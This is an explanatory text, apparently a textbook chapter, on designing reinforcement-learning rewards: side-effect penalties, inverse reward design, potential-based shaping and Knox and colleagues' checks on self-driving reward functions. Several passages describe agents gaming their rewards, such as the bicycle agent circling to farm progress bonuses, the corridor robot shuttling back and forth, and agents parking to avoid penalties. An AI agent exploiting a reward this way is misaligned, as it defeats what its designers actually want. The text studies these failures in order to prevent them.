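Instead of naming the vase, an author can penalise disruption itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The author has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and the obvious choices go wrong.

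If the baseline is the state at the start of the run, the agent also loses points for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues test this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the diner gets the sushi, but the agent can end up undoing its own useful work. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

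The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. When the agent has just placed a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, so the calculation must also project both states forward, with the agent doing nothing, to detect the later breakage. Amodei and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be harmful too, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

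For the measure d, an author could simply check whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. But this gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all N states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

Here reach(s, z) is, in its simplest version, the probability that the agent can ever get from s to z.

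The delivery robot makes a convenient test case. With 200 cells, a parcel that is either on board or delivered, and a vase that is either intact or broken, there are 800 states. At first the robot can reach them all, if it may drive on after the delivery. Once it breaks the vase it can reach only 400, so d is 400/800 = 0.5. Delivering the parcel is also irreversible. It costs another 0.25 if the vase is already broken, and 0.5 if it is still intact. Suppose a delivery through the vase returns 15 before penalties, one around it returns 11.5, and parking returns 0. (The example ignores the mark that a scrape would leave.)

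| β | Through the vase (15 − 0.75β) | Around it (11.5 − 0.5β) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.5 | break the vase |
| 20 | 0 | 1.5 | go around |
| 30 | −7.5 | −3.5 | park |

The penalty works for β between 14 and 23. It is the same for a delivery and a breakage, since both remove half of the reachable states. Only the task reward separates them, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on the same balance to let a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette. The penalty also gives too little weight to repeated damage. In a corridor with many vases, the penalty is 0.5β for the first breakage, 0.25β for the second and 0.125β for the third, and by the tenth it is less than a thousandth of β.

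"Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" tested its penalty on small grids. With relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, the agent didn't stop a person from eating sushi or put a rescued vase back where it would break, and it received a larger penalty for greater damage. The paper doesn't claim a complete solution, because there may be other bad incentives it doesn't cover.

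### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) takes a related approach, known as AUP. The designer first picks some auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_N, which stand for other things that the agent might have to do. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted return that the agent could still get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with a₀, doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula, here with one common choice of scale for positive rewards:

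R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary rewards, and if it does nothing it can still earn 10, 8 and 6 under them, 24 in all. Breaking the vase lowers the second to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The penalty is then λ × 8/24, or λ/3. If driving around the vase changes none of the three, the robot takes the detour when λ/3 is more than 3.5, which means λ is above 10.5.

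The second auxiliary reward depends on the vase, but the designer needn't have planned that. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents behaved cautiously and effectively even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and that results on small grids compared favourably with those of a reachability method. The idea is that an action that changes the agent's prospects under many rewards probably changes them under the true reward too. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalises gains in ability. If the robot picked up a master key, it could earn more under many rewards, so it would lose points.

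But useful side effects can incur the penalty as well as harmful ones. An agent may also find perverse ways to reduce a penalty on its influence. Amodei and colleagues, who discuss a different measure of influence, give the example of an agent that destroys a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. The penalty also depends on how the reward's author describes the state, since a spinning fan can be described as an unchanging part of the room or as a constant stream of changes.

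AUP's penalty can also take a lot of computation, because it requires the best achievable return for every auxiliary reward. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded in 2019 that both AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Overman and Bayati add that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

Their own method replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. It raises λ after each observed harmful action and lowers it after harmless ones, until harm occurs at about the rate the user chose to tolerate. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the measured rates came close to the chosen targets. The method won't protect a vase that nobody checks, because it depends on somebody registering the harm.

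Other recent work varies the penalty itself. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, averaged over several estimates of future return. *RLVP* (2026) tests penalties for rule violations that a program can check, so it doesn't deal with unmentioned side effects. But it found that when the penalty had no task reward to offset it, success fell to zero in every training run. The paper calls this effect the "inaction trap", and the robot that parks at β = 30 is a similar case.

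### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also treat its table as evidence of what the author wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on the circumstances in which the author wrote the reward. Suppose she tested the table in a building without vases. A table with a large vase penalty and a table with none produce the same behaviour there, so her omission is no evidence of how much she minds a broken vase. The building did have walls, and the table led the robot to avoid them, so candidate rewards that ignore walls become less likely.

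The method has four steps:

1. List candidate true rewards. Each is a set of weights w on measurable features, such as moves, scrapes and broken vases.
2. Work out how the robot would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward w̃. Call the average features of that behaviour φ̃.
3. Give each candidate a probability. It is high if the behaviour scores well under that candidate, compared with what other written rewards would have achieved.
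4. Plan cautiously, because several candidates usually remain.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the candidate before the robot sees the table, and k measures how good the author is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential term over all the rewards she could have written. Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible because each possible reward requires solving its own planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

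The fourth step can change what the robot does. Suppose three candidate weights for the vase remain equally likely, −10, 0 and +10. Driving through the vase then returns 5, 15 or 25, and going around returns 11.5 regardless. A robot that maximises the average return compares 15 with 11.5 and breaks the vase, as it would if the weight were zero. A robot that plans for the worst candidate compares 5 with 11.5 and goes around. So uncertainty about the vase protects it only if the candidates are negative on average, as in the one-in-four example, or if the robot plans for bad cases.

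Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer had never considered lava, which covered 5% of the test map. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of ground, including lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive across the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design treated the reward weight for lava as unknown and reliably avoided it.

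In the harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The designer scored targets at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and fitted a linear formula to 1,000 samples of these three. Because the samples included no lava, the formula gave lava cells arbitrary scores. The cautious robot still mostly avoided them, but it did noticeably worse when the designer first used a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and a single lava cell labelled as a target could attract the robot.

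Another test examined *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly through behaviour the designer did not want. Two sensors agreed about every cell during training, but in the test one sensor read a lava cell as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot headed for a cell that both sensors identified as a target.

A cautious robot also avoids new things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The worst case also depends on what the robot compares it with. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions, including the worst case for each state, the worst case for a whole route, and a comparison with reference features. In the Lavaland tests, taking the worst candidate separately at each step worked better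 than choosing one for the whole route.

The method can't find the true reward if it is missing from the list of candidates, which in these experiments contained only linear rewards. It also assumes that the author's reward produced reasonably good behaviour in the training environment. If the robot broke a vase during her tests and she didn't notice, the method treats the breakage as behaviour she wanted. Candidates that penalise broken vases then become less likely, so the robot grows more confident that breaking vases is acceptable and keeps doing it.

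## Extra rewards that speed up learning

Even a correct reward function can leave a robot with almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the only reward is the +20 for a delivery. An untrained robot moves at random, so its chance of driving the ten-move route without a wrong turn is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. It may still reach the right office after wandering for a long time, but until then every run returns 0, and the robot has no basis for preferring one move to another. Subtracting 1 for each move doesn't help much, because all runs that hit the time limit without a delivery still have the same return.

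Designers therefore add hints, called *shaping rewards*, such as a small reward for every move that brings the robot closer to the office. These are meant to help the agent quickly learn behaviour that the task reward already favours, not to define the task.

### A hint can change the task

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, four steps from its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the run. The designer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. A robot that drives straight to the goal gets 4 + 5 = 9. A robot that goes back and forth between two cells for 100 steps gets 50 and never reaches the goal. If a run is limited to 100 steps, the highest possible return is 57, which the robot gets by going back and forth for 96 steps and then driving to the goal.

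Discounting can hide the fault. At γ = 0.9, a robot one step from the goal gets a return of 6 by entering it and about 4.7 by backing away and shuttling back and forth forever, so it enters. Once γ is above about 0.92, shuttling has the higher return. A designer who raises γ to give distant collisions their proper weight may therefore make a previously harmless hint harmful.

The best-known real case involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to learn to balance and to ride to a particular place at the same time. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first experiments. Their reward function gave rewards for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50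 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

A designer can stop the loop by giving each bonus only once, for example on the first visit to each cell. But a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes in discussing rewards written by language models. In the first version of the robot's table, the short route returned 15 and the long one 11. If only the long route passes through a lobby, a one-time bonus of 5 for reaching it raises that route's return to 16, and the robot takes the detour.

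### Hints that cancel out

A better fix for the corridor is to subtract a point whenever the robot steps back. Moving back and forth for 100 steps then earns 50 − 50 = 0, while driving to the goal still earns 9. The navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* use this kind of extra reward. At each step, the agent receives a constant times the decrease in its distance from the goal, so moving away cancels the reward it gained by approaching.

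Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method and traced some well-known shaping failures to hints that lacked the required form. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The hint for a step from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

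Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of γ, so it cancels. (The factor γ in the hint is there to make the powers match. Safety-Gymnasium's formula lacks it, so with discounting it has this form only approximately.) If the potential of the final state is zero, what remains is −Φ(s₀), and the shaped return is

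G − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return without hints.

The robot can't influence Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the run starts. The hints therefore shift the return of every run from that start by the same amount. Since a policy's expected return is an average over runs, every policy's expected return shifts equally too, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Likewise, from any state s in the middle of a run, the return shifts by −Φ(s) whichever action the robot takes, so the best action in that state stays the same.

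In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so the potential is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.9 the hints look odd one at a time, but they add up correctly:

| Behaviour | Hint at each step | Discounted sum of hints |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 4 |
| Shuttle between the first two cells forever | 1.3, −0.6, 1.3, −0.6, … | 4 |
| Stand still forever | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, … | 4 |

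Even standing still earns a small positive hint at every step. This doesn't change which policy is best, because all three behaviours get a total of 4 from the hints, and only the first also gets the 5 for reaching the goal (worth about 3.6 after discounting).

The proof doesn't require Φ to be a good estimate, so the best policies stay the same even if the potential is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses a model that interprets images and text to help construct the potential. The best policies also stay the same if the potential changes during training, a result the paper credits to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

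Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that this converse needs an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that an earlier form of the main result appears in Porteus (1975). A designer who knows the task may find other safe hints. In the lobby example, a one-time bonus of 1 instead of 5 would have left the short route ahead, by 15 to 12.

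### Where a run ends

The proof requires a potential of zero in the state where the run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that without this condition, an agent can choose the worse of two final states. In its example, one final state gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The potential of the state before the choice is the same for both options and cancels out, so the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ. It picks the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

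Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. The last hint then cancels the sum of the earlier hints, except for the constant −Φ(s₀). Removing the hint from the last step isn't enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end can create the same imbalance.

A time limit also ends a run. Suppose there is no discounting and the corridor robot runs out of time after 100 steps. If the cell where it stops keeps its usual potential, a robot that stops one cell short of the goal has collected 3 points in hints, and one that stops at the start has collected none. If the final potential is set to zero, both collect 4 points, the same as a robot that reaches the goal. Grześ adds that the same cell can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

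Under this rule, if a collision ends the run eight steps from the goal, where Φ is −8, the potential jumps to zero and the robot receives a hint of +8. A step towards the goal earns only +1. The hints from a given start still add up to the same total however the run ends, so crashing doesn't become the best policy. But a robot that has never reached the goal has received few rewards as large as the one for hitting a wall.

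Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, looked for this effect in LavaCrossing, a small grid task where the agent must find the one gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the run with no task reward. Their potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along, a step into the lava earned a hint of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. Such deaths only waste time in simulation, but a physical robot making similar mistakes would hit walls.

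### Learning speed

The theorem is about which policy is best under the reward, not how soon an agent finds it. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based hints makes the same updates as an agent without hints whose Q-values start out higher by the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess at the Q-values. The agent needs less experience if the guess is good, but has to unlearn it if it is bad.

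The ideal potential Φ for a state is the highest expected return available from it. The best action then always has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. A designer who already knew these returns would have little need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate of them. Klassen's slides describe an estimate for a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and works as intended 80% of the time. An attempted move makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, so the estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a cell 16 steps away, the estimate is −20.

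For tasks with stages, the potential can rise as the agent completes each stage. In a second grid from the slides, the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. If the whole task takes about 50 steps, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The delivery robot could have a similar potential that rises when it picks up the parcel.

A distance estimate can mislead when walls are in the way. If the office lies just behind a wall, the straight-line distance falls as the robot approaches the wall and rises again as it drives round to the door. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the length of the shortest open path, using agents that saw only a small square of cells around them. In LavaCrossing, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents without hints, but the straight-line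 potential didn't detectably help. They also tried a one-sided bonus, like the first one in the corridor, that rewarded approach without penalising retreat, and none of the 20 runs with it learned the task.

The shortest-path potential also had failures. In a version of the task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was the small positive hint for standing still in the corridor table. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still earned a small penalty instead, but the loops persisted, so this hint can't be the whole explanation.

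Even the ideal potential can fail to help if the agent's starting Q-values are poorly chosen. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave this potential to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. The agent learned quickly when they were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. If the starting values are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the best one. If they are too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than everything untried, so the agent repeats it.

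Software may also rescale rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists this rescaling among the features of modern training systems that designers must check before relying on the guarantee.

### Keeping away from walls

A penalty for coming near a wall may be a hint or part of the task. If the manager only minds scrapes, the penalty is a hint that the robot receives before it touches anything. If she wants the robot to keep its distance because people dislike watching it grind along the skirting board, the penalty is part of the task.

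Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes the second kind of case, in a project on video game characters. The agent had to get around two walls to a goal and was rewarded for getting there quickly. It took the shortest path and dragged along the walls, which no human player would do. A penalty for being close to the walls pushed the agent too far out when it was too heavy, but with a better balance the agent took a more central path. In one badly balanced version, the agent drove to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal.

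The delivery robot shows how narrow the range of workable penalties can be. Suppose it receives 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no discounting. The direct route takes six steps, five of them next to a wall. The central route takes eight steps, two of them next to a wall because of a narrow doorway. The robot can also park in the open. If each step next to a wall adds a penalty of p, the return is 4 − 5p for the direct route, 2 − 2p for the central route and 0 for parking.

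| Penalty p | Direct route | Central route | Parking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | direct |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | central |
| 1.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 0 | park |

Only penalties between about 0.67 and 1 produce the central route.

Suppose the designer instead turns the penalty into a potential, with Φ = −p next to a wall and 0 elsewhere. The robot loses p when it moves up to a wall and gets it back when it moves away. The returns are then 4, 2 and 0 for every p, so the robot no longer parks, but once fully trained it always takes the direct route along the wall.

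Microsoft Research used potential-based shaping to combine the preference for open space with the task reward, and reports that agents did the task well and kept away from the walls. The theorem implies that a fully trained agent would go back to the shortest path, but training may have stopped before that point. The subtraction Microsoft Research describes also omits the factor γ, which leaves a small lasting reward for staying in the open.

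A second technique from the same project suits a real preference better because the designer can state how much speed she would give up. If the agent loses 1 point per second, a limit of −15 means it must arrive within 15 seconds. The software raises the weight on keeping away from walls while the agent is faster than the limit requires and lowers it when the agent is too slow. In the tests, an agent whose limit equalled its starting performance never moved away from the walls. With looser limits, agents kept farther from the walls on average.

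A designer can usually tell whether a penalty is a hint or part of the task by asking whether she would still want it if the robot already drove perfectly. If not, it is a hint and belongs in the potential. Otherwise it belongs in the task reward, at a size she is willing to defend, because potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. If the table gives a broken vase a penalty of zero, even an excellent potential won't stop the robot from driving through the vase, and may help it learn to do so sooner.

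## Testing a reward function before training

An author can find the vase fault in the delivery robot's reward table without training an agent. The table gives a return of 15 for driving through the vase and 11.5 for driving around it, but the manager would prefer the robot to drive around it. A test like this needs only the reward function, a few imagined runs and someone's opinion of which runs are better.

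Knox and colleagues developed eight such checks and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Their sample of 19 publications included every paper they found on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 and reconstructed each reward function in full, mostly by writing to its authors. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts describe the field in those years.

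| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to behave, and nothing guarantees that they are harmless |
| 2. Preference order | Of two runs, the one that everybody considers worse has the higher return |
| 3. Indifference points | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained agent misbehaves in a way that raises its return |
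| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the return |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until a particular agent performed well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a run |

A reward function that fails any of the first five has a fault. The last three are warnings that call for a closer look.

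### Comparing whole runs

People find it hard to score runs consistently, but they can often tell at once which of two runs is worse. The second check uses these easy judgements. The author picks two runs whose order nobody disputes, adds up the rewards in each, and checks whether the better run has the higher return. If it doesn't, the reward function has a fault, and the fault is serious if people strongly prefer the run with the lower return.

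Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a toy version in which the car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 point for crashing. The car that crashes finishes with 3 points and the parked car with 0.

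This calculation was possible for nine of the ten reward functions (collisions can't happen in the tenth paper's task), and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than parking. The appendix by Knox and colleagues shows how wrong the numbers could be. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017), who introduced the CARLA simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, the crashed car gets about 501 points and the parked car gets none. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) subtracted 10 points for a collision and gave a car at top speed 1 point per step. At 30 steps per second, a rate that Knox and colleagues had to assume, the car earns that much in a third of a second.

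One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. Excluding it leaves six of eight.

These sums leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Where the parked car returns 0 and the moving car earns points steadily before it crashes, discounting would only have favored the moving car, because it shrinks the final penalty more than the points earned earlier.

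The same comparison works for policies that involve chance. Suppose a taxi's reward is the fraction of the route it covers. One service always drops passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, so they are equally good under this reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

It also helps to say in words what the return counts, and Knox recommends reward functions for which this is easy. With −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the travel time, so the task is to arrive quickly. With +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other, the return is the number of approaching moves, which is why the corridor robot gained by shuttling back and forth. Giving 0 for an approaching move and −1 for any other removes that gain, but the return then counts wrong moves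 instead of time. It also depends on the designer's judgement of which moves are right, which will be wrong if somebody moves the goal.

### Indifference points

A reward function can rank success above parking and parking above a crash, and still favour reckless driving. The third check measures how much risk it allows. The author looks for the probability of success, p, at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked. This is the *indifference point*, and it solves

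G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each run. That such a p exists is the continuity axiom of utility theory.

Suppose a completed drive of 10 km returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway returns −20. Then 0 = 10p − 20(1 − p), so p is 2/3. A car that completes two drives for every one that ends in a crash scores the same as a parked car, and a car that does slightly better should set out. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance that people can judge:

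km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of completed drives per crash, here 2, and the 0.5 is the half-drive before the crash. The result is 2.5 × 10 = 25 km. This penalty makes one crash every 25 km acceptable, though it may have looked stiff because a crash wipes out the value of two good drives.

If the author wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash, p/(1 − p) has to be 99,999.5, and the crashed drive has to return −999,995. If the car earns 1 point per kilometre, it has collected 5 points by the time it crashes, so the penalty for the crash itself must be exactly one million. In the first version, the return of −20 consists of 5 points of progress and a penalty of 25, which matches the break-even distance of 25 kilometres per crash. Whenever points grow evenly with distance and parking returns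 0, the break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, so an author can calculate it without solving for p.

A designer who can't judge how much a million points of reward is worth can use money instead. Knox and colleagues point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against costs. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of driving is worth $1, a reward function that uses that figure breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km.

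Two of the nine driving rewards had ranked parking above a crash, and both did badly on this check. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections with a reward function that subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing returns 0.8, waiting until the time limit returns −1, and a crash halfway returns −10.1. Trying to cross therefore breaks even with waiting at p = 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 110 metres.

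The other was LeTS-Drive (Cai and colleagues, 2019), which steers a car through a crowd. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5), the severity formula that Abouelazm and colleagues review. It was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even rate of about one crash per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues based their human standard on police-reported collisions in the United States. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of this drunk teenager, and a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the teenager would be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward function.

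The human figures are very rough, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, and police reports leave out many small bumps that a simulator counts. The result for LeTS-Drive depends heavily on how the parked car is scored. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, so a successful drive returns −31, and a car that stands still for two minutes returns −120. A crashed drive returns about −2,340. The appendix prints −516, but only the larger loss fits both the formula and the published result. Knox and colleagues ended the wait at two minutes, although Cai and colleagues didn't treat that limit as part of the task. If parking returned 0, even a perfectly safe drive would score worse than staying parked. The same change to Isele's reward only moves the break-even rate from 110 metres to about 260, so Isele's reward fails either way.

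### Penalties too large to learn from

A designer might object that no car could learn to drive with a million-point penalty for crashing. At first the car crashes constantly, so it correctly learns that it isn't good enough to drive, and it stays parked. The SafeLife agents that gave up their task under heavy penalties are a real example. On this view, the reward has to be lenient so that the agent can gather experience.

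Knox and colleagues reply that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the agent currently drives, but the true reward describes the task and shouldn't change with the agent's skill. In the 10 km example, a return of −20 for a crash is enough to keep a car parked if it would crash on half its drives. Once it crashes on one drive in a thousand, those crashes lower its average return by only 0.03 points, so it has little reason to become more careful. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that is raised step by step to its true value. The low penalty then works as a temporary shaping reward that is gone by the end of training. They didn't test this, and in their conclusion they list a demonstration as future work.

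The training software can also shrink a large penalty. Knox warns about *clipping*, which cuts every reward off at fixed limits. If a reward function gives +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a crash, limits of −1 and 1 reduce the crash penalty to −1. On a 10 km route, with parking at 0, the crash rate at which driving scores the same as parking rises from one per 10 million km to one per 15 km. An author should therefore calculate this rate using the rewards the agent receives.

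### Hints, loopholes and gaps

The first check is whether the reward function follows Knox and colleagues' rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers broke this rule, and thought two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

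Knox and colleagues defend including a term for fuel because fuel matters in itself, even though the term also discourages the burst of speed that would avoid a collision. If the weights are correct, trading a little fuel for a little safety, or the reverse, can only raise the total utility. By contrast, nobody values the centre of the lane for its own sake, so an agent can collect points for staying there while the drive gets worse.

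Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated its hints from its task reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only three reported how much return their agents earned. In most of the others, readers couldn't tell whether the car crashed often because the reward encouraged crashes or because training had failed to prevent them. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write down the task reward first, add any hints separately, and report both returns.

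Checking for loopholes requires a trained agent. The designer takes a run in which the agent did something undesirable and edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour. If the edited run has the higher return, the problem is more likely to lie in the training. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already found them and adjusted the rewards.

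A designer needs a list of relevant attributes to check whether a reward function is missing any. Knox and colleagues used progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They judged that all ten reward functions lacked at least one of these, though they call this judgement highly subjective. For instance, a reward for progress that ignores the passengers' experience gives the car no incentive to accelerate gently.

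The opposite mistake is to count an outcome twice, as when the reward function penalizes the robot once for a lost move and again for wasting time against a wall. A car's reward might contain a collision penalty and a repair bill, both of which count the dent in its own bumper. The author can't delete either one, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair bill also covers wear. She has to remove repairs from the collision penalty and keep the rest.

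The last two warnings concern how the designer worked. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues tuned their rewards by trial and error, which can fit a reward to one learning algorithm and leave its effects with other algorithms unknown. Only one of the ten papers stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and ending conditions in full. These details can determine whether a reward function passes the tests. If the car receives 1 point per step, going from 10 steps per second to 30 triples the reward it receives per second of driving, while the penalty for a collision stays the same.

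### Scoring agreement with a human ranking

A designer with several candidate rewards may want to know which of them comes closest to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of runs, which may include gambles between runs. The expected returns give a second ranking of the same set. The coefficient is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, between the two:

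(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In an example from the paper, a successful drive has a return of 10, parking has 0 and a crash has −50. A fourth option succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This gamble ranks above parking by expected return, but a person would probably prefer parking. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

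If the crash returned −100, the gamble would fall to −1 and the coefficient would rise to 1. It would stay at 1 for any heavier penalty, so it would be the same for a reward that breaks even at ten successful drives per crash and one that requires a hundred thousand. A perfect score shows only that the reward fits the comparisons somebody thought to make. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. A reward that ranks success first but a crash above parking matches a person's preferences on two pairs out of three and scores 0.33, although no sensible designer would use it. Checking which pairs disagree, as well as the score, helps catch such errors.

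The coefficient doesn't require a "correct" reward function for comparison, and it isn't affected by differences that don't matter. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves it unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the compared runs start from the same states. Muslimani and colleagues prove both results for runs that never end.

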